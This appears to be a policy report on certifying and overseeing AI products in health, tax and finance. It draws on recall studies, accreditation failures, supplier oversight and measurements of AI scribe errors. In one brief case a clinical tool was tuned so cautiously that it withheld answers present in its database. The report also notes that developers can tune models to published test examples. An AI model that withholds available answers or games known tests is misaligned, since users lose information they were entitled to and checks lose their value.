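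*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered 903 devices and took into account how long each had been on the market. Companies had recalled 43 of them by the end of August 2024.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.69% |
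| **None** | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.91% |
| **Information missing** | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.40% |

The last column gives a statistical model's predictions for one typical device, a North American radiology product that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems. For every 1,000 such devices, the model predicts about 37 recalls in the first year if the company reported a clinical study, and 54 if that information is missing.

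Ren and colleagues report a main result of a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices with missing information. This means that, among devices not yet recalled at a given time, those with missing information had a recall rate 39% higher than otherwise similar devices with a reported study.

The estimate is very uncertain. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval). At the low end, devices with missing information would have a recall rate 16% lower than that of the others, and at the high end their rate would be about three and a half times as high.

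Ren and colleagues nevertheless count this as evidence of increased risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. This standard allows up to a one in five chance that there is no increase. If a conventional 95% interval lay entirely above 1, that chance would be at most one in 40.

The raw recall rates differ much more, at 2.6% against more than 7%. The model reduces this difference partly because it adjusts for other differences between the devices, such as whether they include hardware. It also shrinks weak associations towards zero, a sensible precaution with more than 30 possible factors and only 43 recalled devices.

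However, the model may also understate the effect of testing, because it adjusts for malfunctions that users or manufacturers have reported. If poor testing leads to malfunctions and malfunctions lead to recalls, comparing only devices with similar malfunctions leaves out that part of the effect.

Devices known to have no clinical study also show a puzzling result. They had the highest raw recall rate, but Ren and colleagues do not list them among the groups that met the 80% standard. If lack of testing were the main cause, the effect should be at least as clear for these devices as for those with missing information.

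The two studies are not independent, because both used the FDA's list and must have counted many of the same devices and recalls. A device's reported clinical study may also have been poor. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied Ren and colleagues' data on clinical studies, reports that any details of the study design were available for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study.

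### Other explanations for the recalls

Hardware is the most important alternative explanation for the higher recall rate that Lee and colleagues found among untested devices. In the data used by Ren and colleagues, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If makers of scanners and monitors are less likely to report clinical studies, the equipment may account for part of the higher recall rate.

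Many of these recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a probe handle that could crack, a low battery, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A clinical study of the algorithm would probably not have found these faults. Other recalls involved faults closer to what a buyer of AI software would worry about, such as scans that appeared the wrong way round and a program that could display another patient's images.

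Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices they studied but accounted for 92% of the recall events. They suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch products too early. But a large company probably also sells more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault, and may have more staff to investigate complaints.

A company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in general, with better engineers and more thorough checks before each release. Its devices might have fewer recalls even if the study found nothing. Requiring the same study from a careless company would not necessarily make its products as safe.

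If the FDA began to require clinical studies for one type of device but not for a similar type, researchers could compare how recalls changed in each group. The new rule might also lead companies to look for faults more carefully, which would complicate the comparison. Clinical testing plausibly prevents some recalls, but nobody can yet say with any confidence how many.

### The missing comparison group

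All of these studies compare authorised devices with each other. They cannot show whether these devices are safer than software that no regulator has examined, because device regulators record recalls only for products that the law treats as devices.

Counts of official reports can make a regulated product look less safe than an unregulated one. Suppose two AI scribes each leave an allergy out of one note in every thousand, but only one is a medical device. When the device's maker finds the fault, it may have to report it to the MHRA and tell its customers. The other company can fix the fault in its next update without telling a regulator. There could then be one official report for the device and none for the other scribe, although the two are equally unsafe. Since the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, most simple scribes have not qualified as medical devices.

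A serious failure can therefore be missing from the recall records. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which was built into hospitals' record software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers reported in 2021 that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Such tools often fall outside device review. Hospitals learned of this problem because outside researchers compared the alerts with patients' outcomes.

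Even among regulated products, a recall depends on somebody noticing the fault. Lin and colleagues found that 38.9% of devices with reports of malfunctions or injuries were recalled, compared with 4.0% of devices without such reports. Some of the devices without reports may have been safe, but others may have had faults that nobody reported. Under-reporting to the FDA's database is well documented.

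Lin and colleagues note that AI devices have lower recall rates than other 510(k) devices, including surgical and implantable ones. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that their errors are easier to miss. A surgeon can see that an instrument has broken, but a doctor who trusts an algorithm's negative result may never learn that the patient had a tumour. If the patient returns a year later with advanced cancer, the doctor may not connect it with the software.

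Researchers could compare certified and uncertified AI scribes directly, without recall records, by playing the same recorded consultations to both and counting the missing allergies and invented diagnoses in their notes. The results would be much more useful to a hospital choosing between products than the number of official reports each company had made.

It would still not show what certification itself had achieved, since a company with a better scribe may be more willing to pay for a certificate. Researchers would need to test the same products before and after certification to find out. They might find little difference for a product like TORTUS's scribe, which X-on said would work as before. Any gain in safety would then have to come from earlier preparation for the audit or from closer monitoring afterwards.

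### Website seals and adverse selection

An older market does allow a comparison between certified and uncertified products. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that vouched for their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had a seal with other popular sites. He judged their trustworthiness using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted advertising software.

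Edelman rated 94.6% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, as trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of sites without its seal. Certified sites were therefore about twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the people or companies most eager to join a scheme are those its organisers should least want. A site with a poor reputation, or none, has more to gain from a seal than a well-known shop, which may not need one because customers already trust it. If the certifier's checks are weak, the site can get the seal as easily as the shop.

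A seal gives useful information only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In the notation of probability, the condition is:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, the TRUSTe seal appeared on 874 of about 516,000 trustworthy sites (1.7 per 1,000) and 50 of about 13,200 untrustworthy sites (3.8 per 1,000). Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

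The problem seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating when Edelman did his study, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Well-regarded early members had given the seal a reputation that later members could exploit. But Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites had not changed.

TRUSTe may have been less strict because it earned fees, of up to $7,999 a year, only from sites it accepted. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards but, according to Edelman, did not require any member to change its practices as a result.

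When Edelman first published his findings, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the criticism, replying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules.

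The reply is right that TRUSTe could have done some good if it attracted bad sites and made them somewhat better, even though its members were worse than average. Edelman's comparison cannot rule this out. But a visitor who saw the seal would have been wrong to think the site was safer than others.

BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. Three sites are too few to prove much, and the advantage did not hold when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy scheme to new ones.

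The effect of self-selection on AI products could depend on how hard a certificate is to get. Few companies would pay for a Class IIa audit, as TORTUS did, if they expected to fail. A Class I declaration is much easier to make, so it deters fewer companies with weak products. The NHS registry is in between, because suppliers need evidence from NHS users, which probably keeps out some of the weakest products.

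Approved bodies in Britain also earn fees from the companies they certify. The conflict of interest is smaller than TRUSTe's because the MHRA designates these bodies and can act against one that is too lenient. Some conflict remains because a developer can choose between approved bodies and may prefer the one it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

### NHS-accredited apps that failed privacy tests

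The NHS has had problems with accreditation before. Its Health Apps Library, launched in March 2013, listed apps that it had accredited as clinically safe and compliant with data protection law. Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues tested 79 of the library's 88 apps over six months for *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (2015). They entered invented patient details, intercepted what the apps sent over the internet and checked what the apps stored on the phone.

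No app encrypted the personal information it stored. Of the 35 apps that sent identifying information over the internet, 23 did so without encryption. Four of those 23 also sent health information, so someone on the same network could have read it along with the person's identity.

The library had relied largely on what developers told it. Developers had to declare whether their app transmitted data and, if so, show that they had registered with the data protection regulator. Registration proved that a developer had accepted a legal duty, but not that its app complied. The researchers had to intercept the apps' traffic to check compliance.

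The study by Huckvale and colleagues shows that users could not rely on accreditation for the protection it appeared to promise. The study did not test apps outside the library, which may have been just as bad or worse, so it does not show that accreditation attracted careless developers, the pattern Edelman found for TRUSTe. The researchers recommended that such schemes at least warn users about risks, and ideally make developers fix security problems before release. They did not conclude that the NHS should abandon accreditation.

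### Health record software that passed its tests

The American certification scheme for health records has had outside testing for years, but the tests have often been weak. Raj Ratwani, who led a 2015 study of the scheme, told HCB News that 30% of developers had not attested to designing their software around users' needs. Their products were certified anyway. This matters for safety because a confusing screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug or dose.

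Even developers that did the required usability tests could learn little from them, and a product could pass and still be dangerous on a busy ward. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites an evaluation which found that the tests did not require a representative group of users or realistic clinical situations. The tests also did not cover the changes that hospitals make when they install the software.

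Later requirements to test products in real use have not solved the problem. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* (2025) examined how the largest developers reported their tests of sending patient information between care providers. Readers generally could not tell from the results whether the exchange worked in practice. The certifying bodies checked whether the reports were complete, much as the NHS hub does with applications.

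Some developers have allegedly cheated on certification. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest American suppliers of health records, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*). The government alleged that the company had hidden from the certifying body that its software did not meet the requirements (American Hospital Association, 2017) and had paid customers to promote the product.

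According to *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022), eClinicalWorks allegedly programmed its software with only the drug orders that the certification test required, although the software was supposed to handle drug orders in general. The product would have passed the test and then failed with other drugs. Six health record companies reached settlements worth $379.8 million in total, and the government accused four of them of misrepresenting their products to get certified. None admitted wrongdoing.

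Apathy and colleagues recommend that certifying bodies keep the specific tests secret and check more products after sale. Secrecy may matter even more for language models, because a developer can tune a model to do well on known examples without intending to cheat. If HMRC published sample tax records for developers to practise on, it would need to withhold others for its own checks.

Defenders of certification can point out that the scheme gave the government grounds to act against developers that lied to get a certificate. Those lies could cause the government to make incentive payments it did not owe, and the law on false claims allowed it to recover some of the money. HMRC would find it much harder to do the same over its AI guidance, because developers make no declaration about it.

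## Does a duty on the firm reach its software supplier?

Financial conduct rules do not require the software itself to have a certificate. They rely on the firm, which answers to the FCA, to put pressure on a developer that usually does not. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The firm pays for mistakes, so it wants safe software.
2. It can tell safe software from unsafe software.
3. It has enough bargaining power to insist on the safe kind.
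4. The developer responds by improving the product.

If a step fails, customers may still get compensation, but the developer has less reason to fix the fault.

### The firm's reasons to want safer software

A firm's incentive depends on what it expects to pay, which may be much less than its customers lose. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 50 customers a year a wrong answer that costs each of them £600, or £30,000 in total. If only ten complain and the bank does not look for the others, it refunds £6,000. A safer chatbot costing an extra £10,000 a year would look like poor value to the bank, although it would save customers £30,000.

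The Consumer Duty strengthens the incentive because the bank has to look for such harm itself, and a fine could cost far more than the refunds.

Some evidence suggests that firms take these risks seriously. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that firms' risk teams were cautious about AI, possibly in part because they wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance, and that this caution may have delayed its use. A developer that cannot answer a risk team's questions could therefore lose a sale. However, the participants were speaking to their own regulator, with FCA and Treasury observers present, and no small advice firms took part.

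Firms are also unsure what the rules require of them when they use a supplier. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the Mills Review that its members wanted more clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to complex supply chains and unregulated technology companies. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some members favour non-binding examples, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem. A bank that does not know how much testing the FCA expects will struggle to write the requirement into a contract.

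### What firms know about the software they buy

The most recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which reports the fourth survey of AI by the Bank and the FCA. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Among the systems that firms rated as most important, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. The total number of these systems also grew, so the number supplied by third parties must have risen by more than half.

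Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. For firms that rely on these without deep knowledge of the product, the evidence that it is safe may come largely from the company selling it.

Respondents also had trouble supervising suppliers. Just over half (54%) reported difficulty applying the principles of model risk management, the checks banks normally make on their own models, to vendors' models. For 34%, limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, which suggests that some firms do hold back when they lack information.

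Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services* notes that 46% of firms in the 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used. The problem was worst with third-party systems, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The measures differ too much to show whether understanding has since improved.

These figures cover all kinds of AI, and firms assessed their own knowledge. Only about 100 firms completed the full 2026 questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a *Financial Times* report. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems, so the figures for systems mainly describe large firms.

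A firm may be able to check whether a model is accurate without understanding how it works. Several participants at the Bank's roundtables argued that firms should emphasise testing and monitoring more, because tracing how a complex model turns inputs into outputs is no longer realistic. For example, a bank could ask a chatbot about the bank's own mortgages and compare the answers with the mortgage terms.

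The difficulty is the number of tests. If a product makes a mistake with probability *p* each time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* tests reveal none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one product makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 1,000 and another in one out of 10,000. An adviser who carefully checks 100 letters from each has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes in either, in which case the adviser would not learn that one product is ten times worse. The adviser would have to check about 3,000 letters from the worse product to have a 95% chance of finding even one mistake.

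A large bank can automate thousands of tests if it knows the right answers and its questions resemble those of real customers. A small advice firm might not write 3,000 letters in a decade. It could pool its results with other firms, but only if they all used the same version of the product. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of the consortium, a forum run by the Bank and the FCA, warned that suppliers often change their products at short notice.

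### Bargaining with the developer and the model supplier

Participants in the Bank's roundtables said that negotiations with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers did not know what regulated firms needed in order to comply. Firms are therefore asking for terms that suppliers do not routinely offer, so their duties are at least affecting the negotiations. It is less clear what terms they obtained.

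Some participants expected the market to develop minimum standards eventually. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree them sooner. They may have wanted to save time, but even banks and insurers may also find it hard to get the terms they want on their own.

A firm's position depends partly on how many suppliers it can choose from. In 2024 the three largest AI model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms reported, compared with 73% for cloud services. In 2026 three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported relationships for cloud services and computing power. In March 2026 the FCA identified reliance on third parties by asset managers and other investment firms as a concentration risk, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*.

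Firms may have even less choice than these figures suggest, because competing products can use the same foundation model. A bank that switches chatbot developers may find the same underlying weaknesses behind a different interface.

The bank also usually contracts only with the developer, which contracts separately with the model supplier. The bank might be the developer's most valuable customer, but the developer is one of the model supplier's many thousands of customers. The bank can probably persuade the developer to update the chatbot's reference documents or add a review step. The bank and the developer may both be unable to persuade the model supplier to change the model or delay an update.

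A customer can put the most pressure on a supplier by threatening to leave. techUK argues that British financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice. But some participants at the Bank's roundtables expected switching suppliers to become harder as firms build AI agents into their main business processes. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, though only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Dependence on critical third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

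Small firms have less power over their suppliers. Members of the consortium thought that smaller firms were less willing to build their own models and more comfortable relying on third parties. They also thought that pressure to adopt AI quickly made it harder for these firms to develop the necessary skills. This was only the impression of a forum with many members from large banks and technology companies, but it is plausible.

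A large bank can employ specialists to negotiate, and can sometimes threaten to build the product itself. An advice firm with three staff will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or cancel its subscription. A general practice buying a handful of AI scribe licences likewise has little to offer in return for the monitoring rights that NHS England wants in contracts.

### The developer's response

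A developer under pressure from a bank can respond without improving its product. It could offer to cover certain losses for a higher price, cap its liability, or tell the bank to have staff check every answer. It could also fix the fault only in the version it sells to that bank. But if all customers share one version, a small advice firm benefits from the bank's testing and bargaining without paying for them.

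Without such a customer, a fault can persist even when fixing it would be worthwhile. Suppose an error costs each of 200 advice firms £500 a year, or £100,000 in total, and the developer could fix it for £20,000. No single firm would pay £20,000 to save £500 a year. The developer would gain from fixing the error if enough firms threatened to leave, but many may not have noticed it. Common minimum standards would help, and so would letting regulators request test results directly from the developer, as American insurance regulators have proposed.

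The evidence of customer pressure is better outside finance. In the survey of security policies, nearly all the makers of connected products for businesses had a policy, even though they had no legal duty to have one. But a buyer can check for such a policy in minutes, while checking a language model's accuracy may take thousands of tests.

The Bank and FCA survey figures show how firms buy and supervise AI, but not whether the Consumer Duty has led developers to improve their AI. Comparing products from before and after the Duty took effect in July 2023 would not show this either, because language models improved rapidly over the same period.

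A better test would study developers that sell the same product to FCA-regulated firms and to businesses with no similar duty. If the regulated firms received error logs, extra checks or more accurate versions first, the Duty would be a plausible reason. Researchers could also ask developers which changes began with a request from a regulated firm. They would still need to compare error rates or losses to learn whether customers were better off.

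### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

British regulators can put pressure on a few suppliers directly, without relying on financial firms to do it. The critical third parties regime, created by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier after consulting that supplier and the regulators.

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier's critical services to the financial sector. They can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) explains that these rules set outcomes, much like the FCA's rules for firms. Suppliers must manage risks to their critical services, test how well they would cope with disruption, and keep regulators and customers informed during incidents.

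The FCA also expects the regime to encourage suppliers to share self-assessments with the firms they supply, where appropriate. This could give a small firm information it would not have obtained by negotiating alone.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover British or European subsidiaries of the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). These five supply services such as investment technology, financial data and payment systems.

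None of the nine mainly develops foundation models, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside the regime. The cloud companies sell access to AI models, and Google develops its own. But the regulators oversee only systemic services. The Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), does not list those services, so it is unclear whether they include any AI models.

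The Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate critical AI and cloud suppliers. It welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI companies as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The law doesn't limit the number of designations, but the government expects it to remain small. Most companies that make chatbots or drafting tools for financial firms will probably never be designated.

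Designation is meant to reduce disruption. In 2025, firms attributed 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA to a third party, and 37% of those were cyber-related. If the Treasury designated a foundation model supplier, regulators could ask how it tests updates that might disrupt many firms at once. Each bank would still have to check whether its chatbot described its mortgages correctly.

The European Union may bring AI companies under direct financial oversight sooner. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already covers major cloud providers, could eventually cover specialist AI companies too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). That law also concerns resilience, so extending it would probably do more to prevent outages than wrong answers.

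## Can users catch the errors they are told to check for?

A developer that cannot rule out mistakes in its product can tell customers to check the output, and regulators largely accept this. HMRC expects tax software to remind users that they are responsible for their returns. The MHRA leaves simple AI scribes outside device law partly because a clinician reviews their output. The Consumer Duty makes an advice firm responsible for a wrong suitability letter, but the adviser who reads the letter is the person most likely to stop it going out.

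Ontario's government also assumes that users will catch errors. After the province's auditor general criticised its AI scribe programme in May 2026, the minister responsible replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026).

The protection that review gives depends on how many drafts contain errors and what share of those errors reviewers catch. Researchers have often counted the errors in drafts but have rarely measured how many remain after review.

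### Inventions, omissions and wrong attributions

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 participating physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit.

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts in which it was serious | Example (of any severity) |
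|---|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | No record of a CT scan the doctor had discussed |
| **Invented content** | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | A history of osteoporosis with no evidence for it |
| **Real content wrongly included or attributed** | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | A spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were more likely to be serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

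The count of omissions is probably too low. The physicians judged drafts of their own consultations from memory, so a doctor who had forgotten a patient's remark about chest pain would not have noticed it was missing. A second person comparing the draft with a recording would have found the omission.

The scribe in this pilot is more than two years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products. More recent studies suggest that inventions have become rarer while omissions remain common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which found inventions in 2 of 100 summaries and omissions in 25. Summarising existing records is a different task from recording a conversation, so these figures are not directly comparable with the pilot's.

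Error rates also depend heavily on whether researchers count notes or sentences. Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They considered 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect a patient's care. If each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one. A supplier can therefore make the same product look much more accurate by quoting its error rate per sentence rather than per note.

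Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested AI scribes by giving every bidder the same two simulated recordings, whose content the testers already knew. Medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 scribes that won approval. Nine invented content, such as a statement that there were "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

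Supply Ontario approved these products because accuracy made up only 4% of the score and had no pass mark. The vendors also produced the notes unobserved by the evaluators, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems were better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He is probably right about newer systems, but Supply Ontario's results still show that doctors could buy an approved scribe that had got a drug wrong in its approval test.

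### What clinicians correct

In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor measured how much physicians changed 960 of the notes. The median change was 9% of the words, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average change varied widely by physician, with one changing 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

The amount of editing doesn't show whether a doctor read a note or whether the signed version is correct. A doctor may read a draft and have nothing to correct, since the physicians who checked drafts for errors found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of them. A doctor might also rewrite a paragraph for style and leave the wrong dose in place. To measure the share of errors that doctors correct, researchers would need to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note, which Taylor and colleagues did not do.

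Clinicians catch some omissions. Those interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described restoring missing details, and some used the AI scribe only for the sections of a note they considered reliable. But AI-drafted notes can read fluently even when they contain omissions or fabrications serious enough to change a patient's care, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare.

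Some errors are almost impossible for the clinician to see. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other 12. Of the 10 mistakes in which the interpreter mistranslated or left out something the patient said, one scribe repeated 8 and the other all 10. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language understands only the interpreter's version, so the note would match her memory of the consultation.

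The auditor general recommended that AI scribes make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note, which Ontario had not required. Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether this was feasible. The confirmation would show that a doctor had clicked a button, but the doctor could click it without comparing the note with the conversation.

### When the machine is wrong

Experiments on automation bias measure review more directly, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's normal recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers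 had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

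NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians used the AI, though they did not have to. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions first alone and then with an AI system's answer and sources. The study was not randomised, but it shows how the same doctors changed their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

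When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). In the other 17, the AI's wrong answer led the doctor to abandon a correct one. The AI still helped on average, so a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss these errors.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

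*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. They became less accurate with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 (0.2%). The rate of harmful adoption is so low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. The 12 cases are 10% of those errors, which is still much better than the dermatology result. Pathologists can examine the tissue themselves, whereas a doctor reading an AI summary usually has no quick way to replay the consultation.

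Ordinary note review differs from these experiments in ways that could make errors easier or harder to catch. A doctor checking a scribe's note was at the consultation and may remember it well, but she may also be reading her thirtieth note of the day, with no researcher watching.

### Showing users the sources

HMRC expects tax software to identify the sources behind its output, and the FDA recommends that decision-support software show professionals the basis for its recommendations. These disclosures should make errors easier to catch, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

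In the dermatology study, doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctors thought no source supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to dismiss. A source can be genuine and relevant without supporting the software's answer. For example, a tax product might cite HMRC's page on vehicle expenses next to a claim for a van the user never bought.

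How well users catch errors also depends on what they check the answers against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a full document, selected passages from it or an explanation written by a language model. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people trusted them too much and made more mistakes.

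*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment, in which explanations helped people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's assistance. Participants who saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Explanations may have been more useful here than for facts in a long document because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the reasoning. Even with explanations, participants corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers.

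### What testing can find first

Before release, a developer can find many errors that users would struggle to notice. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions using official NHS guidance. Its developer compared it with GPT-4o, then checked all the answers by hand.

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
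| **Questions tested** | 333 | 80 |
| **Major hallucinations** | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| **Omissions** | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

The developer had made the tool so cautious that it sometimes responded that information was unavailable when it was in the database. A test that counted only hallucinations would have made the product look perfect. After the workshop, the developer worked on reducing these omissions.

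Clinicians could at least see these omissions, because SmartGuideline indicated when it could not answer. A scribe gives no such warning when it leaves out an allergy, so its developer needs to test for omissions using conversations whose full content is known.

Zero hallucinations in 333 tests is a good result, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.9%.

Participants at the MHRA's workshop suggested setting acceptable hallucination rates before approval and monitoring them afterwards. They put clinical documentation in a "caution zone", where AI needs close human supervision, but observed that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. A developer can therefore list human review as a safeguard without showing that it works. The MHRA could ask developers for evidence from usability tests in which clinicians review drafts containing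 known errors.

Developers can also design products to make fewer omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded simulated medication histories with video as well as sound, to capture the packaging. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of these were omissions. In one of the other errors, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, an important mistake that a reviewer would still have needed to catch.

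### Tax returns and people without tax training

AI has improved quickly at tax calculations. When *TaxCalcBench* (2025) introduced a set of simplified American tax returns in July 2025, the best models got fewer than a third of them right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's 51 returns in autumn 2026. A return counted as correct only if every figure was right.

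| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model works out the return itself** | 38% | 40% |
| **Model can also search the web** | 66% | 64% |
| **Model turns the tax forms into a program in one attempt** | 95% | 52.5% |
| **Model also tests and repairs the program** | 100% | 95% |

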